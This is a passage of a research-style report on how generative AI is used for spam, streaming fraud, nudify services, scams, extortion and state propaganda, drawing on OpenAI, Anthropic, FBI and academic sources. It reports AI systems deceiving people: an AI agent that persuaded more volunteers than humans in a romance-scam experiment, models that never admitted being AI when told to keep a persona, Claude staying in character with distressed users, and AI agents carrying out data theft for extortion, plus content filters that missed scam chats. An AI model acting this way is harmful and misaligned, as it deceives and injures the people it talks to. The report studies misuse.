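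Website operators can buy sites that already have a reputation, much as spammers take over Facebook Pages. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company stopped publishing, at least for a time, after journalists investigated it.

### Payments from platforms

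An operator doesn't need a website if a platform pays for views. YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that meet its conditions, and other platforms have their own schemes. Kapwing, a company that makes AI video tools, examined 15,000 trending YouTube channels and found 278 that published nothing but slop. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem and How Marketers Can Compete* reports Kapwing's finding that, as of October 2025, these channels had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated $117 million a year in advertising revenue.

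The view counts are much more reliable than the revenue estimates. The AI Track's *Study Reveals Over 20% of YouTube Recommendations Are AI-Generated "Slop"* reports that Kapwing used the midpoints of revenue ranges from Social Blade, a statistics website. Only YouTube and the channels know the actual payments. The estimates also vary widely around the average of about $420,000 per channel. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports Kapwing's estimate that one Indian channel earned $4.25 million a year from videos of an animated monkey in absurd situations.

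It is debatable whether slop like the monkey channel's videos is misuse. Viewers are unlikely to mistake the monkey for a real one, and more than two billion views suggest that many people enjoy it. If misuse means deliberately doing something harmful, a silly cartoon qualifies only if it does harm indirectly, perhaps by taking viewers from other creators. Kapwing's definition of slop also includes content made to influence political opinions, as The Decoder notes, so its total does not measure profit-seeking alone.

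Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts (brief vertical videos) that YouTube showed it. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI slop. This was one account with no viewing history, and people who have used YouTube for years may see much less.

YouTube has tightened its rules without banning AI. In July 2025 it renamed its policy against paying for "repetitious" content. The policy now refers to "inauthentic" content and covers mass-produced videos. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised further measures against slop in January 2026. The channel-analytics company OutlierKit says that YouTube then removed 16 large slop channels with 4.7 billion views and about $9.8 million in annual revenue, which is about 8% of the revenue Kapwing estimated for all 278 channels. YouTube also encourages creators to use its own AI tools, and more than a million channels used them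 in December 2025, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026). The company therefore has to distinguish low-effort AI videos from other AI videos, which is harder than detecting AI.

Payment schemes also shape what people make on other platforms. During the 2026 football World Cup, fact-checkers in seven countries found unlabelled AI-generated images of sexualised female fans going viral. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, named platforms' payments as the main driver, according to a summary by EU DisinfoLab. Many of the accounts also linked to sites such as OnlyFans, where they could sell more content. Some of the images led users to far-right content. Sadeghi and colleagues traced a false story about a new iPhone charger to a TikTok account in Indonesia that posts hoaxes about Apple products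 for engagement. It is unclear whether that account earns any money.

### Royalties from fake listeners

Music streaming fraud needs no human audience. The fraudster uploads songs and has software play them, and the service pays royalties for the plays. The money comes out of other musicians' income because, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains, services pool royalties and divide them by usage. Suppose a service has $1 million to share among 100 million plays. If a fraudster adds 2 million fake plays, the pool stays the same size, so the fraudster collects about $19,600 and everyone else's income falls by about 2%.

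AI makes this fraud easier to hide. Two million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 200 plays each of 10,000 songs might not, and a music generator can supply 10,000 songs cheaply.

The best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run a detector for AI-generated music since the start of 2025. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day that January and more than 50,000 by November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

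Very few people listen to this music. It accounts for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer researcher Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the material was essentially spam, though the company's researchers had first wondered whether it belonged to a new musical scene.

Deezer concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. That is plausible, but the 85% is a share of streams, so it is weak evidence of why the typical track was uploaded. A few fraudsters using software to stream tracks repeatedly could produce most of the fake plays, while a great many other tracks may be hobbyists' songs that nobody plays.

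AI-generated music also accounts for only part of streaming fraud. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent. If AI-generated tracks made up at most 3% of streams, and at most 85% of those streams were fraudulent, then fraudulent streams of AI-generated tracks were at most 2.6% of the total. So roughly two-thirds or more of the fraudulent streams involved other music. The scheme works without generative AI, but AI has given fraudsters a cheaper supply of songs.

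Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, and it keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. Its figures therefore cover attempted fraud. Fraud succeeds when Deezer misses it or when it happens on services that check less carefully, and there are no reliable totals for either. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious.

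### Sexual images as a paid service

"Nudify" services use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Unlike the other businesses here, they charge customers directly for the images, usually through credits or a subscription. The operator's motive is money, even if the customer wants to humiliate a classmate or a former partner.

The best-known estimate of the revenue comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In July 2025, Matt Burgess reported in *WIRED* that Indicator had analysed 85 nudify websites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and may have been making up to $36 million a year. The operators don't publish accounts, so this upper figure depends on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much. It also excludes similar services that operate inside messaging apps.

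Even so, the estimate suggests why the business attracts people. It works out at up to 16 cents per monthly visitor. A content farm earning $1 per thousand advertisements would have to show 160 of them to make as much. Nudify services can therefore prosper with a far smaller audience than a slop channel needs. The people in the photographs usually do not use the service themselves, and they may not know it exists until the pictures circulate.

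### Who is harmed if nobody is robbed?

Fake sexual images clearly harm the people they depict, whether or not those people lose money. The harm from the rest of the spam business is spread thinly over many people and is harder to measure.

Advertisers bear part of the cost. Automated systems place their advertisements without regard to a website's quality, so well-known brands unknowingly pay for space on content farms. Sadeghi and colleagues describe how this happens, and the exposed slideshow network is one example. Some of these advertisements reach real people who may buy something, so advertisers lose less than they spend. There is no good public estimate of either amount.

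Publishers have the best evidence of direct harm. One French-language site republished up to 6,000 articles a day, many of them plagiarised. More than 40 French media companies took legal action, and a Paris court ordered internet providers to block the site (TorrentFreak, *AI-Powered News Piracy Site Blocked By ISPs After Court Sides With Publishers*). Copying on that scale is easy to demonstrate, but lost income is harder to show because it depends on how many readers would otherwise have visited the original articles.

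The claim that spam crowds out musicians and video makers rests more on reasoning than on measurement. When royalties come from a fixed pool, every undetected fake play takes money from someone else. A Short about an animated monkey takes a place that another video could have had. Deezer cites a study for CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, that put nearly 25% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. This is a forecast in which Deezer took part, and revenue at risk will not necessarily be lost. The forecast also covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence about spam in particular.

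AI-generated content misleads many people. Facebook users congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting, although some commenters on the site's AI-generated images posted warnings. Comments don't reliably show how many people are fooled, because those who recognise a fake may scroll past. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the pollster Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people failed a blind test with two AI-generated songs and one by humans. Three songs are too few to show how well people would do with AI-generated music in general.

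How much a mistaken belief matters depends on its subject. Wrongly believing that a picture of a log cabin is real does little harm. But Manach found one operator whose articles falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat and rotten food washed with bleach, and human journalists have repeated other stories that AI invented. An audience-measurement firm found that the 250 AI-generated news sites that Google Discover recommended most had 15 to 16 million French visitors a month in December 2025, three-quarters of them aged 50 or over. By April 2026 there were 23 million, almost 40% of the population. These figures include anyone who visited at least once in a month and don't measure how many believed what they read or changed what they bought.

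Spam can also help scammers find victims. Anyone who publicly praises a fake child's painting shows, under their account name, that they may be easy to deceive. DiResta and Goldstein saw scam accounts reply to such people, sometimes asking for personal information or offering products that didn't exist. Some of these accounts were new and used stolen profile photographs that had been reversed. The researchers did not count the replies or trace any of them to a loss. They also did not find that operators compile or sell lists of commenters, although any scammer could copy the names from a popular post.

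## How much does generative AI add to fraud and extortion?

Fraudsters and extortionists take money directly from their victims. A spammer can profit from a million people glancing at a picture, but a fraudster has to keep a victim's trust until they pay, and an extortionist has to frighten them. There is good evidence that these criminals routinely use generative AI, but it is much harder to tell how much of the money they take depends on it.

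### The "Date Bait" case

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, such as an unexpected text message or an advertisement. In the zing, the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about easy money or alarm about an unpaid bill. In the sting, the scammer gives the victim a reason to pay. Swindlers followed the same pattern by letter and telegram long before AI.

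The fake dating service that targeted Indonesian men, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", went through all three stages. The scammers first paid for social media advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They wrote the text with ChatGPT and aimed the advertisements at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who followed the link reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked them to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent them to the messaging app Telegram.

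On Telegram, both human workers using ChatGPT and automated software messaged the man. They invited him to join a dating platform, where a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated invented clients on their prizes. Once he seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, paying to support a woman in a competition or putting down a deposit on a hotel room.

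For the sting, the scammers made up a final fee. In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error, and promised him a bonus of nearly twice that amount. OpenAI converts the fee to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200. When a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

The scammers used AI to write the advertisements, play the receptionist and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. They also used it to help with the website and the accounts. They still chose the targets, bought the advertising, ran much of the conversation and decided how much to demand themselves. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded, and the scammers could have bought those without AI.

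OpenAI estimates that the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggests they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and the scammers may have exaggerated to impress their supervisors.

A second group, also probably in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. In this case, which OpenAI calls "False Witness", the scammers posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the losses. They promised to charge nothing until victims had their money back, then asked for deposits, consultation fees and a 15% "service fee". They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, but also to make fake bar association cards. Here too, the scammers'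 own messages are the main evidence of losses, which may have been thousands of dollars per victim.

### Inside the scam compounds

OpenAI sees only what its own users type. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers, and most of those scammers were trafficking survivors. They worked on "romance-baiting", in which a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

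The researchers started asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to make their messages more fluent, to translate, and to draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. Compounds also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. Automation was less common. Some compounds were testing AI-written opening messages, or having one worker use AI to carry on several conversations at once, but no one described an operation in which AI ran the whole scam.

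The main obstacle was cost. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model. Compounds also gave the last stage, persuading the victim to invest, to senior specialists because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of the labour in these scams could be automated. That figure is the share of staff in a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar who made first contact with victims or built up their trust. It measures how many people did text-based, scripted work, so it doesn't show how much of that work AI could do well. The researchers found their interviewees mainly through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the interviews can't establish how common AI is in scam compounds generally. But 34 out of 34 reported using ChatGPT, which would be very surprising if only half of all scam workers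 used it.

### The romance-scam experiment

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to test whether AI could build trust by itself. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person with six hours of training based on scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra software that made its messages look more like a person's. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI. All the conversations were platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

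On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both equally, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI.

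The result for the app is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only about 10 people installed the AI's app and about 4 installed the human's. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the standard test considers only those who installed one partner's app but not the other's. On that test, the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

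There are other reasons for caution. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may simply have found one app more useful. The researchers didn't ask anyone to risk money. Gressel and colleagues also acknowledge that their human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice, so the AI might do worse in a comparison with professionals. But the volunteers came mainly from a university community and were probably more used to digital technology than the typical victim, which might have made them harder to fool.

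When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since the volunteers had noticed oddities but explained them away. The result might also mean that a warning at the start would have protected many of them, but the experiment did not test this.

### The planning evaluation

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked 14 models to help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts covering six stages, from planning the crime to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The user either admitted to a criminal purpose or gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security.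 The researchers ran 1,674 conversations, which gave them 20,088 evaluations.

Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses on two six-point scales that the researchers had developed with specialists in law enforcement and policy. The researchers had also compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of human experts. The first scale measured "actionability", or how ready a response was to use in a crime, and 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, which meant a refusal or generic information. The second scale compared the information with the results of a basic web search, and 67.5% of responses were no better.

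Only 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more for actionability, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. The rate was 22.5% for "uncensored" models, which have had their safeguards removed. One of these was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. When the user gave an innocent reason for the request, it had the highest predicted actionability score of all the models, including much larger ones. This suggests that the low scores are partly due to refusals rather than a lack of ability.

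The evaluation probably underestimates what a determined criminal could get from a model, because the researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards. It covered only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images or video. The researchers had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so they relied on experts to judge what a search would find. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so they are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

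### How both results can be true

The evaluation measured whether AI would supply knowledge or documents that a criminal lacked, while in the experiment AI talked to the victim on behalf of people who already had a plan. A scam compound has scripts, training courses and experienced managers, so it has little use for a model's advice on how romance scams work. But it needs an enormous amount of friendly conversation, which a model can supply.

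Safeguards are also less likely to stop AI used as a worker than AI used as an adviser. An open request for help with fraud is suspicious, whereas a message asking someone about their day is not. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations, all from the stages before anyone asks for money. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but for irrelevant reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment. By contrast, Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a set of fake tax demands, which contain open threats.

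The researchers also instructed three leading models to keep up a human persona, then asked them whether they were AI. None of the models said it was AI in any of 300 attempts. A model may therefore give a fraudster little help with planning but still carry out much of the fraud.

### A dating network run mostly by AI

By 2026, at least one business had automated conversations on a scale that the compound workers had not described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from the maker of Claude, describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users had to buy coins once they ran out of free matches and messages.

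The studio still needed gig workers to handle the live video calls and social media follows that Claude could not. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to these real people, and seeing a real face on a call made users less likely to doubt the other profiles. A second model helped the workers by suggesting three replies at a time, from which they picked one.

If a person could send two messages a minute throughout a 12-hour shift, the studio would have needed about 117 people working every day to match Claude's output. AI may have saved the studio those workers' wages, or it may have let the studio run a much larger network, and so reach more victims, than it otherwise would have. Nothing in the case shows which is more likely.

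The harm is also uncertain because Anthropic counted users and messages but didn't estimate how much money the studio took. Someone who spends $20 on coins loses far less than someone who puts their savings into a fake investment, so 25,000 users are not equivalent to 25,000 victims of romance-baiting. But some users were vulnerable, and in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, they disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. It could not see the payments or the deception from within a conversation, and its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

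### The FBI's first count

Case studies can't show how much fraud involves AI. The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which introduced a label for AI in its 2025 data. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with this label, with losses of $893 million. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those labelled as involving AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

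| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to this crime | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
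| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| *All complaints* | *22,364* | *$893.3 million* | *4.3%* | *$39,900* | *$20,700* |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to transfer money. Romance and confidence fraud includes calls in which a fraudster uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, and victims of such calls reported losing more than $5 million. The breakdown by crime covers only 13,496 of the complaints that mention AI, though these account for $799 million of the losses, so the figures for some crimes may be too low.

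The average loss is almost twice as high when the complaint mentions AI, but this doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most other crimes, and it makes up 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. Among investment complaints, the average is only 22% higher when AI is mentioned, and among romance fraud complaints it is lower. The average for business email compromise is based on 135 complaints that mention AI, so a few very large thefts could account for the difference.

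Older people do not seem especially exposed to AI-related losses. Those aged 60 or over reported losing $352 million in complaints that mention AI. This is 39% of the total for such complaints, close to their 37% share of losses of every kind.

The label itself is a bigger difficulty, because the FBI applies it to any complaint that refers to AI. A victim who spent weeks chatting with a scammer may never suspect that ChatGPT polished the messages, in which case the complaint isn't labeled. If scam workers use ChatGPT as routinely as Gressel and colleagues found, many complaints must be missing the label. But the label also covers complaints about fake companies that promised AI-powered trading, even if the fraudster never used AI. The share of fraud that involves AI could therefore be far above 4%, while the share that AI caused could be below 4%.

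Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion overall, according to the FBI, which treats this as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The figure doesn't prove that, because the gap between $632 million and $8 billion would be the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, gave no separate figure for AI when it announced reported fraud losses for 2025. People reported losing about $16 billion, a record and about 25% more than in 2024, including $3.5 billion to impostor scams. People can report the same loss to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

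Many victims report to neither. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's figure multiplied by a general allowance for unreported crime. It therefore measures AI's role no better than the FBI's label does.

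### Extortion

Extortion of individuals often involves sexual images. In 2025, the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, which typically involves a threat to publish intimate pictures of the victim. A blackmailer normally needs a real intimate picture, but nudify tools can produce a fake one. There is little sign of this in the complaints. Only 1,764 extortion complaints of any kind in the breakdown mention AI, though many victims never complain. In December 2025, the FBI also warned of criminals who altered images to convince families that a relative had been kidnapped.

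The evidence that AI adds something substantial is stronger for extortion of organisations. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins and with deciding what to steal, analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. This work would ordinarily take a team with several kinds of expertise. The reported sums are demands, so they don't show what the criminal earned.

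Anthropic's September 2026 report has more cases of this kind, several of which the company attributes to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the provider to pay. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A separate Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim.

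Anthropic judges uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible, by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But there is no record of how long the intruder would have taken without AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were stealing data for extortion before AI. It also chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found.

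The best evidence of uplift is that some of these criminals seem to have known little about the systems they were robbing. They gave the AI a general goal, and it examined the network, wrote the necessary programs and reported the results. Someone who doesn't understand the victim's network probably would have failed without AI, whereas a skilled intruder might have succeeded more slowly.

The FBI's figures can't be used to measure how much generative AI adds to ransomware. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and they recorded no losses. A company that discovers a theft rarely knows what software the thief used, and the FBI's ransomware losses normally leave out lost business and the cost of repairs.

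### From use to uplift

Suppose a gang takes $1 million a month before it adopts AI and $1.1 million afterwards, with nothing else changed. If it polishes every message with ChatGPT, all $1.1 million involves AI, but AI added only $100,000. Nearly all available figures on fraud measure how much of it involves AI rather than how much AI adds. No one appears to have published a comparison of what the same criminals took with and without AI.

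Fraud was clearly growing fast before generative AI was widely available. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Losses rose by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years, although the largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025, at more than $4 billion each. A jump in losses when the tools appeared might have been evidence that AI added a lot to fraud. But these totals can't settle how much it adds, because too many other things affect them, including the price of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to report.

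The best-supported ways that generative AI helps fraudsters are by reducing labour and overcoming language barriers. A scammer who speaks only Chinese can now court someone in Spanish or Arabic, and a scam operation can run thousands of conversations with far fewer employees. Because each conversation costs less, scammers can also profit when fewer targets pay. The evidence that AI is more persuasive than a human scammer is much weaker, because it comes from only 22 participants and doesn't include any professional scammers.

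Savings on conversation may not raise income by the same amount, because other parts of a scam can limit it. OpenAI concludes that how scammers reach their targets significantly affects their success, however much AI they use. The compounds still depend on a few senior specialists to get victims to invest, and every gang has to move the money through banks, payment apps or cryptocurrency. If AI doubled the number of victims ready to invest but the same specialists could handle only a few more, the compound's income would rise only slightly.

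Fraudsters' use of AI is well documented, but its effect on total fraud losses remains unknown. The criminals probably have the data needed to measure it. The "Date Bait" operation kept financial accounts and tracked the performance of each department. If police seized similar records from a compound that adopted AI partway through the period they covered, they could compare its income per worker before and after.

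## What has generative AI changed for political and ideological actors?

Political operators use generative AI much as fraudsters do, to do familiar work with fewer people. They use it to write posts, translate them and invent fake citizens to post them. A fraudster soon knows whether a victim has paid, but propagandists and the researchers who study them may never learn whether anyone changed their mind. There is good evidence that AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce and critics easier to monitor, but little evidence so far that it has won propagandists a larger audience.

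### From status reports to fake citizens

The most detailed picture of a state operation comes from the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The user also had ChatGPT polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and foreign opponents. According to one draft, 300 operators were working on these campaigns in a single province, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

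The user said the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, mostly with models they ran themselves, such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the staffing figures also come only from the user. But its investigators found online traces of several campaigns the user described. One was a 2023 hoax claiming that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, which included a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone.

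Much of the work described in these reports doesn't require AI. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, forged US county court documents and put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The size of the staff also suggests that in late 2025 AI was assisting the operators rather than replacing them.

Smaller groups may gain more from generative AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude, some of them run by firms for hire. In one, a single person in Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that had Claude produce batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and were meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator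 rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. A Kenyan operator requested tweets in batches of 50 that were to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

Other operators used AI to help run their organisations. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for a local radio station and draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also drew up political criteria for judging the staff's articles. The operator's side did the scoring, then had Claude recommend whom to dismiss. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

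Three Iranian state institutions used Claude for campaign plans, manuals and databases of targets. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. A government can usually find that staff, so AI may have saved these institutions money without giving them a new ability. It may have made more difference to the Bangladeshi operator, who would have had more trouble hiring a newsroom.

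### Watching and silencing critics

Surveillance doesn't need an audience, so it may benefit from AI more than propaganda does. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks.

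These cases don't show how accurate the investigations were. An AI model may well misclassify people's politics, and anyone wrongly identified as an opponent could still be harmed.

The Chinese operations combined surveillance with harassment. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. In one case, operators reportedly provoked a government critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. The user also mentioned supporting some false complaints with AI-generated screenshots. The operators had also targeted Li Ying, a better-known dissident, but both his and Hui's accounts were still active.

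### One prompt, six tweets

Propaganda needs an audience, and a case that OpenAI calls "Fish Food" shows how little AI helps with that. A user linked to the pro-Kremlin network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, with view counts ranging from 57 to more than 150,000.

The account behind the most popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, and the account behind the least popular had 827. The first account had about 700 times as many followers, and its tweet received about 2,600 times as many views. Followers probably explain most of the difference, though there were only six tweets and their wording differed. Some of the followers and views may be fake. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI.

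The Chinese operations fit this pattern. In one update, the user reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. That is a modest threshold for success, and the user had good reason to exaggerate. The campaign against Takaichi did even worse. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

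Propagandists who can produce unlimited text still have to find readers, and some do so as Facebook spammers do, by acquiring existing Pages. In an operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user who was probably Russian wrote posts for a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower". The Page had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from someone with no connection to the campaign.

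### How far campaigns spread

Investigators often describe a campaign's reach with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. The lowest is for content that stays in one community on one platform, and higher categories require wider spread. OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to rate 12 of the campaigns in their 2026 reports:

| Category | How far the content spread | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the campaign's own network | "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI); pro-government tweets in Kenya (Anthropic) |
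| Two | Several platforms or websites, but no sign of spread to real communities | Fake news sites run from France; fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters; an exiled Iranian opposition movement (all Anthropic) |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" (OpenAI); Iranian state institutions; fake news in Bangladesh; a campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates (all Anthropic) |
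| Four | Mainstream media | "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone", a campaign in Argentina (both OpenAI); radio broadcasts in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) |

None of the 12 reached Category Five or Six. Anthropic said it would have needed evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy to rate the Emirati campaign above Category Three.

The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign was a typical failure. Users who probably worked from China had ChatGPT write short comments and draw cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X, where most received little or no response. A connected group of accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI was therefore investigating a campaign against itself, but it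 gave the campaign the lowest rating, which suggests that it was not trying to exaggerate the threat.

The scale measures where content appeared rather than how many people saw or believed it. "No Bell" is in Category Four because African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who doesn't seem to exist, even though the campaign's largest Facebook Page had only about 3,000 followers. "Fish Food" is one category lower, although the main Rybar channel on Telegram has 1.4 million subscribers. An obscure news site can raise a campaign's rating more than a large social media audience can.

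Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. Four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian outlets including Sputnik and RT, and at least some of it was broadcast. These outlets already had audiences and might have filled the same airtime without AI.

### Before and after AI at a propaganda site

The best direct evidence of uplift comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles before and after it adopted AI. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word from a few partisan outlets. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from a wider range of sources. The researchers could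 date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that one article favoured Republicans and Trump.

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site started using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would show a larger increase. The articles also covered more varied topics. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

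Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison like this for fraud. The comparison measures production rather than influence, and the operators may also have changed their staff or budget at the same time. Even so, more than doubling output without making articles less persuasive is a substantial gain.

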